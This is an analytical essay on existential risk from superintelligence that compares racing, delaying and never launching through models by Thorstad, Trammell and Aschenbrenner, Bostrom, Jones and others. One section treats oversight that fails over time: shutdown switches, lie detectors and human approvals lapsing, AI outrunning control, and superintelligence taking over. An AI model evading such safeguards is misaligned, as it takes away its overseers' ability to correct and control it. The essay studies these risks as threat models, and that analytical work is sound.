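Many people who think the present risk is high also expect it to fall. *Charting the precipice*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, defines the *time of perils* hypothesis as the view that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through this period. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets discovering how to destroy themselves. Some survive by limiting what their members may do, while others perish. Ord argues similarly in *The Precipice* that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that the next few centuries will test whether it can protect itself.

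Anyone who believes that the hazard is high today but that humanity may still last for hundreds of thousands of years has to believe that the hazard will fall. It may not, so defenders of this view need to explain why it would. They usually appeal to growing wisdom, settlements on other planets, an aligned superintelligence that prevents other catastrophes, or growing wealth that people spend on safety.

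The philosopher David Thorstad examines most of these explanations in *High risk, low reward* and finds them weak. He argues against the belief that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because so many centuries could follow. If every century carries the same risk r, humanity can expect only (1 − r)/r further centuries, which is four when r is 20%. Eliminating this century's risk would add one century on average, whatever r is.

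Reducing this century's risk is much more valuable if risk falls afterward, but only if the drop comes early and is very large. The table gives the expected gain, in centuries of human life, from cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. The survival chances in the second column follow from Thorstad's assumption of a 20% risk in each perilous century.

| Length of the perilous period | Chance of getting through it | Gain if later risk is 1% a century | If 0.1% | If 0.01% |
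|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

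The right-hand column uses a risk of 0.01% a century, which is Ord's estimate for natural dangers alone, so human-made risk would have to disappear almost completely. Over a few thousand years, survival depends more on the length of the perilous period than on how low the risk falls afterwards. With a later risk of 0.1% a century, humanity has a 62% chance of lasting 3,000 years if the period lasts two centuries, and about 11% if it lasts ten.

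### Wisdom, space and superintelligence

Pessimists blame today's risk on new technology, and future technology will probably be far more powerful. Thorstad therefore thinks they need to explain how humanity will soon learn to manage it. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. On unity, he argues that a country with 5% of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk if it acted for everyone, which he considers far too little. But this doesn't show how far the risk would fall, since people who cared twenty times as much about safety might reduce it by much more or much less than a factor of twenty.

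Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these account for very little of the total risk Ord estimates. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence in control of Earth could probably deal with a few colonists on Mars, and that terrorists able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to another planet. He accepts that settlements many light years apart might have time to prepare for a spreading disaster, but such settlements are millennia away.

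In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall replies that humans, like other species, are more likely to survive if they are spread widely. Some settlements might also cut themselves off deliberately. How much this helps depends on how likely a single disaster is to reach every settlement. If there is a 1% chance of such a disaster each century, the risk of losing all the settlements cannot fall below 1% per century, however many there are. Settling space might even create such disasters. According to The Space Review, the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* puts space settlement in the same category as nuclear war and recommends waiting at least several centuries.

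Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most for choosing an AI strategy, which is that superintelligence could end the time of perils. He explains in a footnote that this argument raises too many difficult questions to settle in one paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, addresses the argument and treats superintelligence as a pure transition risk, meaning that it will not kill us later if it is impossible or if humanity survives its arrival. A benign system with no rivals might also neutralise the other dangers, although the reply accepts Thorstad's point that it would have to do so permanently.

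The first part of this reply assumes that one launch determines the outcome. If people keep building systems with new goals, each may bring its own transition risk. A single benign system could prevent that by controlling what everyone else builds, but the Sienickis would count this as a catastrophe if it permanently took away humanity's influence over its own future. Anyone who accepts their definition of survival and relies on such control to keep the hazard low would have to show that people would keep that influence.

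### How wealth could reduce the hazard

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer the most detailed explanation of why the hazard might fall. They start with a world that has no safety policy, where the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The cumulative hazard is then the sum, over all levels of technology, of

hazard rate at that level × time spent at that level

If progress permanently doubles in speed, humanity spends half as long at every level and the cumulative hazard halves. A cumulative hazard of 0.4, for example, would fall to 0.2, raising the chance of survival from 67% to 82%. If the cumulative hazard is infinite, a temporary increase in speed makes no difference, because catastrophe is certain either way. Stopping progress also makes catastrophe certain, because humanity then stays forever at a level with some hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that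 returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

None of this gives a reason to expect more advanced technology to be safer. Their next step is to add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning dangerous methods of production or paying for pandemic detection. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, the hazard rate is

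h = b × A^α × x^β

where b is a constant, β > α > 0 and β > 1. Because α is positive, better technology is more dangerous if x stays the same. Because β is larger than α, a society that froze its consumption and spent all further growth on safety would become safer. The condition β > 1 means that safety spending has diminishing returns.

The planner cares about consumption and, with some discounting, about the future. A number γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The path of the hazard then follows in four steps:

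1. While people are poor, consumption is precious and the future is worth relatively little. The planner sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rises with technology.
2. At some level of wealth, a small sacrifice becomes worth the safety it provides, and x begins to fall.
3. From then on, the planner balances the benefit of 1% more consumption against the danger it brings. If γ is 1.5, each doubling of consumption makes a further 1% worth only 71% as much. The value of the future levels off near a ceiling, so for the two sides to stay equal, the hazard must also fall to about 71% of its previous level.
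4. Consumption keeps growing exponentially, so the hazard eventually falls exponentially and the cumulative hazard is finite.

The result is an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer. Long-run survival is possible in the model only if γ is greater than 1. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for long-run survival. When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant rate.

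With γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, economic growth of 2% a year and a hazard of about 0.1% a year today, the hazard peaks in about 25 years. In the long run it falls by 0.4% a year, so it halves every 173 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a human-caused catastrophe.

In this model, faster growth shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology, and the prospect of a richer future gives the planner more reason to protect it now. But the gains can be small. A sudden jump of ten years in technological progress raises the 65% chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, whereas cutting the hazard by a tenth at every date would raise it by about 3 points.

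Slow growth can be fatal even if it never stops. At these values, if technology grew only in proportion to a power of time, that power would have to be greater than five for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. (The formula in the paper has a sign reversed at this point.)

### When faster progress makes things worse

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion applies to progress that speeds up everything at once. In their simple example of what can happen otherwise, the hazard is A × x, where x falls in proportion to 1/(1 + t)² as laws and safety tools improve on their own schedule. If A grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If A grows in proportion to the 1.5th power of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. If AI companies race ahead while laws change at their usual pace, the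 situation may be closer to this example than to balanced growth.

If the danger comes from developing technology rather than from having it, the hazard also depends on the speed of progress, raised to some power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time spent on each stretch of development but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. Without any safety policy, these effects cancel when ζ is 1, as they would if each experiment carried a fixed risk. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk of each stretch.

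A planner who is already making sacrifices responds to faster progress with stricter safety. A brief acceleration then lowers the risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

which is 5 at the values above. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula makes this look easier than it is, because it lets one safety effort protect against every experiment under way. That is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy. If all the danger comes from development, stopping completely is the safest course, since nobody then runs the later experiments at all.

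Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a newer version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, that rate may be finite if the yearly hazard rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation, but it is above zero if there is any state risk.

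The safest speed of development depends on how much of the hazard comes from existing technologies and how much from new developments. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year at today's speed, and the part from new developments rises with the square of the speed. If existing technologies cause 0.08 percentage points and new developments 0.02, the safest speed is twice today's. If the shares are reversed, it is half today's. Two people who agree on the total hazard could therefore disagree about whether to speed up or slow down.

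### Whether societies would behave like the planner

Thorstad's objections concern an earlier version of the model. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Aschenbrenner treated consumption as the source of danger, with a separate safety sector to reduce that danger. Thorstad points out that the risks pessimists worry about most are driven by advances in machine learning and biology, not by consumption. This objection largely doesn't apply to the newer model, in which technology raises the hazard directly.

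He also doubts that societies can always make themselves safer by moving workers and research money into safety. Technology for deflecting large asteroids away from Earth could also be used to direct one at Earth, and Ord thinks researching it would be a bad idea. This challenges the assumption that β is greater than α. If that assumption is false, the planner cannot reduce the hazard without reducing consumption, and catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero.

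The assumption of good policy is harder to defend. Each country gets only part of the benefit of reducing a global risk and would rather leave the cost to others, and politicians have to win the next election. A participant in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that fear of conquest can make countries spend money on war and dangerous technology however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* also names lack of coordination as something that could keep the hazard from falling.

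Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. They argue that a slowdown lowers the long-run risk from existing technologies only if the policy failure is severe and lasts long enough to outweigh the benefits of growing wealth. Rivalry over superintelligence might be such a failure, since it could cause a catastrophe long before wealth had much effect. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter suggests that hurrying past the peak in risk may not work if the peak is very high, as it might be with advanced AI. The commenter would prefer to lower the peak by devoting a larger share of resources to safety without slowing growth.

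In the model, wealth makes people safer largely because they accept severe restrictions sooner, so the model doesn't support leaving AI unregulated. Stagnation in the model means that all technology stops, whereas people under a permanent ban on superintelligence could still develop vaccines, better monitoring and safer energy. The model therefore doesn't show that such a ban would be fatal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that selective changes of this kind, which McAleese also favours, may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology.

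### Why oversight might fail in the long run

Even if wealth reduced every other danger, AI could keep the hazard from falling. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight, the last of their four survival paths, could keep working for thousands of years.

Most safeguards depend on something fallible, such as a person who approves important decisions, a switch that turns the AI off, or a detector that reveals when the AI is lying. Cappelen and colleagues call this bottlenecking. If survival requires the safeguards to work on each of a thousand independent occasions, and they work 99.9% of the time, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving them all. To raise this to 95%, the safeguards would have to work 99.995% of the time. The calculation is too pessimistic if the same causes determine most of the outcomes, because the occasions are then not independent.

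More capable AI could also help people build better safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues reply that from time to time a system will gain an ability that existing methods cannot control, and humanity will be exposed until the methods catch up. They call this equilibrium fluctuation. If it happens once a century and carries a 2% risk to humanity's survival each time, humanity has a 55% chance of lasting 3,000 years, even though it is safe almost all of the time.

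Success might not last either. If AI systems are powerful and perfectly safe, developers will want to make them more powerful, perhaps giving up a little control for a large gain in ability. Safety could also be temporary if a misaligned system turned out to be harmless. Cappelen and colleagues imagine very intelligent AI systems that leave Earth without hurting anyone, after which AI companies go back to building systems they can use and the danger returns.

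This argument shows that occasional lapses are likely, but not that the cumulative hazard is infinite. That depends on whether later lapses are as dangerous as earlier ones. If each carried half the risk of the one before, starting from 2%, humanity would have a 96% chance of surviving all of them. Risk could fall like this if AI approached physical limits, or if methods that controlled one generation of systems worked increasingly well on the next. But more powerful systems could also do more damage during each lapse. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to expect lapses but don't estimate how their danger changes over time.

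If the argument is right, delay is most useful when researchers spend the time on alignment, because better monitoring alone would leave humanity depending on monitoring indefinitely. But alignment also relies on fallible people and methods, so there must be a reason to expect it to last too. A permanent ban avoids the contest between safety and capability, but it requires keeping every government and company from resuming AI development.

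### Decisive and accumulative risk

All these calculations allow for many dangerous moments, but they assume a catastrophe happens at one of them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The paper contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken societies until another shock causes a collapse they cannot recover from.

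Researchers usually discuss the smaller harms as social or ethical problems. AI systems spread disinformation, help criminals attack computer networks, expose private data and make mass surveillance easier. They may also put people out of work. Each of these harms is survivable alone, but together they could damage trust, markets and democratic institutions, so that a shock in one place causes failures elsewhere that reinforce each other. That shock could be fairly modest and need not come from AI.

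The hazard in this process depends on how often shocks occur and how fragile society has become, and nobody would see a particular moment at which humanity took the risk. A one-off launch risk therefore cannot represent it. Suppose a serious shock occurs about once every twenty years and initially has a 0.1% chance of causing permanent collapse. If societies repair the damage from AI as it occurs, the risk of collapse over a century is 0.5%. If they don't, and the chance that a shock causes collapse doubles every twenty years, the risk over the century is 4.4%, and a shock at the end of the century has a 3.2% chance of causing collapse.

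The definition of existential catastrophe can exclude accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as treating an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in sum. An analyst who uses that definition strictly will give accumulative risk a probability of zero without examining any evidence. *The Economics of p(doom)* classifies gradual disempowerment as accumulative. In this scenario, people slowly lose their influence to AI, which could happen without any collapse.

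Kasirzadeh describes a causal route but does not estimate its probability. The argument is weakest on permanence, because disinformation and unemployment could do lasting harm without ruling out an eventual recovery.

On the accumulative view, a race would put more AI into use before institutions could adapt. Delaying superintelligence would help less than it seems to if companies kept introducing existing systems everywhere in the meantime, and even a permanent ban on superintelligence could let risk keep accumulating. Rules on AI use and work to make institutions more resilient would matter under all three strategies.

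### What this means for racing, delay and restraint

The first line of this table comes from the earlier comparison of launch dates, with a 20% launch risk that twenty years of safety work would halve. The other lines change only what happens to the hazard over the following centuries. All the figures are chances of lasting 3,000 years:

| What happens to the hazard | Launch now | Launch in 20 years | Never launch |
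|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence cuts it from 0.1% to 0.001% a year; otherwise it stays at 0.1% | 78% | 86% | 5% |
| After a launch, AI outruns oversight once a century, with a 2% risk each time; without one, the hazard stays at 0.1% a year | 44% | 48% | 5% |
| It halves every century, with or without superintelligence | 69% | 78% | 87% |
| It stays at 0.1% a year, with or without superintelligence | 4.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

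Waiting twenty years beats launching now in every line, because it halves the launch risk and adds at most two percentage points of background risk. So none of these views about the distant future supports a race by itself. Racing would be the better choice only if background risk in the next few years were much higher, or if safety work achieved very little.

Whether to launch superintelligence at all depends on how much it changes the later risk. If people would become safer just as quickly without it, perhaps through growing wealth and careful policy, launching it only reduces the chance of survival. If only superintelligence can end the time of perils, permanent restraint is by far the worst choice over 3,000 years, even if AI remains fairly dangerous after the launch.

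If the hazard never falls, humanity has little chance of lasting three thousand years under any of the three strategies, and their survival chances differ by only a percentage point. Over one century, launching now gives a 72% chance of survival, launching in twenty years 81% and never launching 90%. Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts and extends them to superintelligence would therefore learn more from comparing the strategies over the next century than over three thousand years.

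## Replacing survival of the species with other goals

All the rankings so far score strategies by humanity's chance of survival. Someone with a different goal can accept every probability used in these rankings and still prefer the opposite strategy.

Nick Bostrom has argued from two very different goals. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he reasoned as a utilitarian who counts all future people equally. Every year of delay wastes resources that could have supported vast numbers of good lives, but galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years out of a billion would lose 1% of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

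That figure includes only the lost time. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting would cancel out the whole percentage point. Even so, the essay has been very influential. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the EA Forum, calls it the intellectual foundation of the view that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing, medicine or even war, because it could end humanity.

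### Counting only people who are alive now

Bostrom's 2026 paper, the source of the surgery analogy, takes a *person-affecting* view, on which only the interests of existing people count. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people, not because it prevents future generations from existing. About 170,000 people already die every day.

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by the rate, which gives about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching as long as

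(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. More generally, the condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%, or 67% if life is also twice as good.

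### When the launch can wait

The choice between now and never leaves out safety progress. Suppose that the launch risk falls at a rate r. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This is Binder's rule for the survival of the species, with ordinary death in place of extinction. The rule includes m₁ because people still occasionally die after a successful launch. Bostrom's value for m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which is 25 times the background hazard in Binder's example, so people who care about their own lives should accept much more risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should launch when it falls to 18.6%, while Binder's threshold is about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, they should wait 9.4 years instead of 39.

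Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their lives. The first is discounting. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year now. An expected 1,400 years is then equivalent to 32.6, and an expected 40 years to 18.2. This makes a successful launch worth 1.8 times as much as the remaining life people already expect, instead of 35 times, and the 97% limit falls to 44%.

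The second is quality of life, which Bostrom assumes to be twice as good after the launch. The third is diminishing returns, because few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. Using estimates from health economics, he makes the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, so a life twice as long is worth 1.67 times as much.

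Each row of the table keeps the features of the rows above it. The waits come from Bostrom's tables, and the limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

| Feature added | Highest acceptable risk, if the choice is now or never | Best wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (life expectancy only) | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 14 years |
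| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years | 76 years |
| Life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None | 27 years |
| Diminishing returns | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 32 years |

When safety progress is slow, how long to wait depends heavily on these values. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, people who agree on every probability could want to launch today or in 29 years, depending only on how they value their future. Faster progress narrows this range. If the risk halves every year, all four versions give a wait of between three and four years.

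Making life after the launch even better has a limited effect on how long it is best to wait. If that life is ten times as good, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is still 4.1 years (with discounting but without diminishing returns). Once life after the launch is good enough, people mainly want to survive to enjoy it, and a safer launch makes that more likely.

The paper's first table of waits wrongly lists 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. The formula gives 31.4 years, as a commenter on Bostrom's paper recalculated.

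The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the first version of the model, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with sixty. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster.

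Someone who thinks seventy years is a full life would disagree, because the old would then have little to gain and the young a lot to lose. Bostrom replies that such people are probably picturing the illness and loneliness of old age today. Even under those conditions, more than two-thirds of the hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

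### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research may go faster once researchers can work on the actual system. Bostrom therefore divides the future into a first phase, before anyone has AGI (artificial general intelligence, which the paper doesn't distinguish sharply from superintelligence), and a second phase, when it exists but nobody has deployed it widely. In one of his schedules, the risk falls at these rates in the second phase:

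- 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, while researchers probe the real system for the first time
- 25% a year for the next year, as the easiest problems run out
- 5% a year for the five years after that
- 2% a year from then on

Suppose that AGI is five years away and that the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If a launch today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. For a 50% risk it is 1.3 years, and for a 95% risk, five years.

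Many of the best pauses in the paper last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when progress slows in its schedule. The advice to pause briefly is therefore only as reliable as Bostrom's guess about when these slowdowns occur. If the fast period lasted five years, the best pause could be much longer.

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can bring AGI forward. If the risk today is 50%, the best strategy is to skip the five years of waiting and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch risk is 26% instead of 20%, but more people live to see the launch. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is most appealing if systems do little harm before deployment. If nearly finished systems doubled the death rate, for example by spreading biological weapons, the best pause would be shorter. In one case with a 20% risk, it falls from 1.3 years to under seven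 months.

Finally, Bostrom adds safety tests. The decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is, and starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Passing a single test at the outset would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50% to 20%, and failing it would raise the estimate to 80%. But such a test can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since a system would pass 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second.

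When tests are available, the best plan is a rule for responding to their results instead of a fixed launch date. In one scenario, the rule delays the average launch from 1.5 years after AGI to 3 years and cuts the average risk from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the average launch forward by two years and raises the average risk by 1.5 percentage points, because a system that keeps passing can launch early. Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

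### Growth against extinction

A third possible goal is economic welfare. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow unusually fast but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society decides how many years to run it before switching it off permanently.

Suppose that each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing everything. Society should then stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Surveys suggest that Americans now value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption, so starting the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life matters more, until the ratio reaches ten.

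How quickly that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Jones's rule gives these results:

| γ | Best time to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2.4% |

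If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never switch the AI on, whichever of these values is right, because 10% growth divided by 2% risk is only five.

The difference is even larger if AI could make everyone infinitely rich. When γ is 1, welfare grows without limit as wealth increases, so society should accept any risk short of certain extinction. When γ is 2, a year of infinite wealth is worth 7/6 as much as a year at today's level, so society should accept at most a 14% risk (1 − 6/7), even if the economy would otherwise stand still.

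Longer lives change this result because extra years don't lose value in the same way as extra wealth. If AI also doubled people's remaining years, the 14% would rise to 57% for someone who doesn't discount the future. Bostrom's limits are so high because most of the benefit in his model is extra life, and he assumes a great deal of it.

Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model by letting the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. Switching the AI off is then less of a sacrifice, and extinction destroys a richer future. When γ is 1, the best time to run the AI falls from about 40 years to 15. When γ is 2 or 3, the best choice is never to switch it on.

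Houlden also asked whether a pause for safety work would be worthwhile if the AI brought 30% growth. A six-month pause that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% or 0.95% raised welfare in only a few cases, all with a low γ. In the rest, the loss from the delay outweighed the benefit of the added safety.

Houlden's first results for longer pauses also favoured pausing in only a few cases, but the code had an error, and the corrected code found more cases in which a pause is best. For example, if γ is 2, the discount rate is 2% and each year of pause cuts the yearly risk by about a tenth, the best pause is about 14 years. This pause raises welfare by only about 1% compared with starting at once, so small changes to the inputs could easily reverse the recommendation.

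### Objections to the life-expectancy goal

Bostrom's paper drew strong criticism, much of it from people who admire his earlier work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the exclusive focus on people now alive very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. Häggström cares about future generations, a concern to which the model gives no weight. Bostrom discusses concern for other living people but expects its effects to roughly cancel out, since some grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake while some grandchildren would hurry to help their grandparents.

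A commenter on Bostrom's paper offers a test of whether people really care only about the welfare of those already alive. The commenter expects almost any politician to call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life, even though this would hardly reduce the welfare of existing people. Another commenter doubts that people care strongly about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a study in which people who were asked directly did not find extinction uniquely bad. Both could be right, because people may care too little about future generations to make large sacrifices for them, but still enough to reject a 50% risk of having none.

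Bostrom replies that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He treats it as one of several ethical theories that each have some influence in a "moral parliament", and he thinks it useful to work out what each implies. He had intended to analyse the survival of the species as well but left it out because of the paper's length. Häggström considers this a way of avoiding responsibility, because if policymakers take the recommendation literally, it won't help much that Bostrom can say it was only an exercise.

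Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the public whether they accept the risk. He guesses that most people, if offered a thousand years of life in return for a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, would think the question mad. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and says that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint on the forum that one can analyse a patient's options while leaving the decision to the patient. He added that the real decision will probably come from a process that is far from ideal, so it helps to know which way to try to influence it.

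Another commenter objects that killing 97% of people for certain, so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, gives the same average life expectancy as a 97% risk of killing everyone. Most people would find that deal monstrous, yet Bostrom's gamble is worse for the species, because the 3% who survived the deal could rebuild. Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, and doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. He also sees a possible moral difference between killing people and allowing a technology to proceed, and notes that the deal would leave survivors and victims extremely unequal. He thus defends the model as a calculation but concedes that life expectancy alone can't settle what to do.

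Other critics accept the goal but dispute how much people would gain from a launch. One questions whether everyone would get the longer life. If only 1% of people did, the average would rise from 40 years to 53.6, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 25%. Another points out that a launch could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude. If a launch had a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years that were each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be 77%.

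Superintelligence may also not be the only way to live longer. A commenter complains that the paper models safety progress in detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will slow ageing within a few decades. Bostrom does calculate that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safe launch at a lower risk of dying than they now face in waiting ten years. On the forum, he agrees that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be a good reason to wait longer. He doubts that either will help enough people soon, because longevity research has been slow and very few people sign up to be frozen.

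### The same probabilities with two goals

To see how much the goal matters, take Binder's example again (a 50% launch risk that falls by 10% a year, and a background hazard of 0.1%) and add Bostrom's assumptions about individual lives:

| Launch | Chance that humanity survives | Life expectancy of people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 years |
| In 9.5 years | 80% | **899 years** |
| In 20 years | 91% | 807 years |
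| In 39 years | **95%** | 548 years |
| Never | Falls towards 0% | 40 years |

Humanity's chance of survival is highest with a launch in 39 years, while people now alive do best with a launch in 9.5 years. If the only options were a launch today and a treaty postponing it for 39 years, the two goals would favour opposite strategies. Launching today would give existing people 152 more years on average, but would nearly halve humanity's chance of survival.

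A modest concern for future generations closes much of this gap. A commenter on Bostrom's paper calculated how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. In the table, the same sacrifice delays the launch from 9.5 years to about 20 and raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 91%.

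The preference for launching today over waiting 39 years also depends on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. That would kill 62% of people now alive within 39 years. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, only about 30% would die in that time, or somewhat more because the group would age. If the true share is 35%, waiting 39 years gives existing people a life expectancy of more than 900 years, compared with 700 from launching today. With more realistic death rates, the best launch date for people now alive moves to roughly 15 to 20 years from now, still much earlier than the best date for the species.

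## Testing how far the ranking depends on the assumptions

Analysts who share a goal can still rank strategies differently, because most of their inputs are guesses. To find out which guesses matter, an analyst can change them and see whether the order changes. Here is an invented example with three strategies, judged by humanity's chance of surviving to year 1,000:

- Launch now, at a 40% risk.
- Slow down for ten years, then launch. Safety work cuts the launch risk by a continuous 15% a year, but each year there is a 3% chance that the slowdown collapses into an immediate launch at the original 40% risk.
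- Halt for the whole 1,000 years.

The background hazard before a launch is 0.1% a year, and a successful launch ends all risk. For simplicity, the slowdown carries ten years of background hazard even if it collapses early. Its chance of survival takes four steps to work out:

1. It lasts the full ten years with probability e^(−0.3), or 74%.
2. By then, the launch risk has fallen to 0.4 × e^(−1.5), or 8.9%.
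3. With the 26% chance of a launch at 40% risk, the average launch risk is 0.74 × 8.9% + 0.26 × 40%, or 17%.
4. Humanity therefore has an 83% chance of surviving the launch, and ten years of background hazard reduce this to 82%.

Launching now gives 60%, and the halt gives e^(−1), or 37%. The slowdown comes first, launching now second and the halt last.

### Changing one input

A *break-even value* is the value of an input at which two strategies give the same chance of survival. To find one, the analyst sets the two formulas equal and solves for the input. With a background hazard of d, the halt matches launching now when e^(−1000d) = 0.6, which makes d about 0.051% a year. Each row of this table changes one input and keeps the others fixed:

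| Input | Value in the example | When the ranking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Background hazard a year | 0.1% | Below 0.051%, the halt beats launching now; below 0.019%, it also beats the slowdown |
| Risk of a launch today | 40% | Above 63%, the halt beats launching now; below 1.7%, launching now beats the slowdown |
| Rate of safety progress a year | 15% | Below 0.2%, launching now beats the slowdown |
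| Yearly hazard of collapse | 3% | Above 39%, launching now beats the slowdown |

To use a break-even value, an analyst needs to know only whether the true value is above or below it. Safety progress could be fifty times slower than assumed and the slowdown would still beat launching now. The ranking of launching now above the halt is much less secure. Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI convert to about 0.07% a year, which gives humanity a 50% chance of survival under the halt, ten percentage points lower than under launching now. A hazard of 0.05% a year would put the halt slightly ahead, and nobody can measure the background hazard accurately enough to distinguish the two values.

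The range tested for each input should reflect how uncertain that input is. Analysts often raise and lower every input by the same percentage, which can hide the inputs that matter most. For example, changing the background hazard by a tenth in either direction moves the survival estimate for the halt only between 33% and 41%. But reasonable people disagree about this hazard by a factor of ten or more, and the estimate is 90% at a hazard of 0.01% a year and almost zero at 1%.

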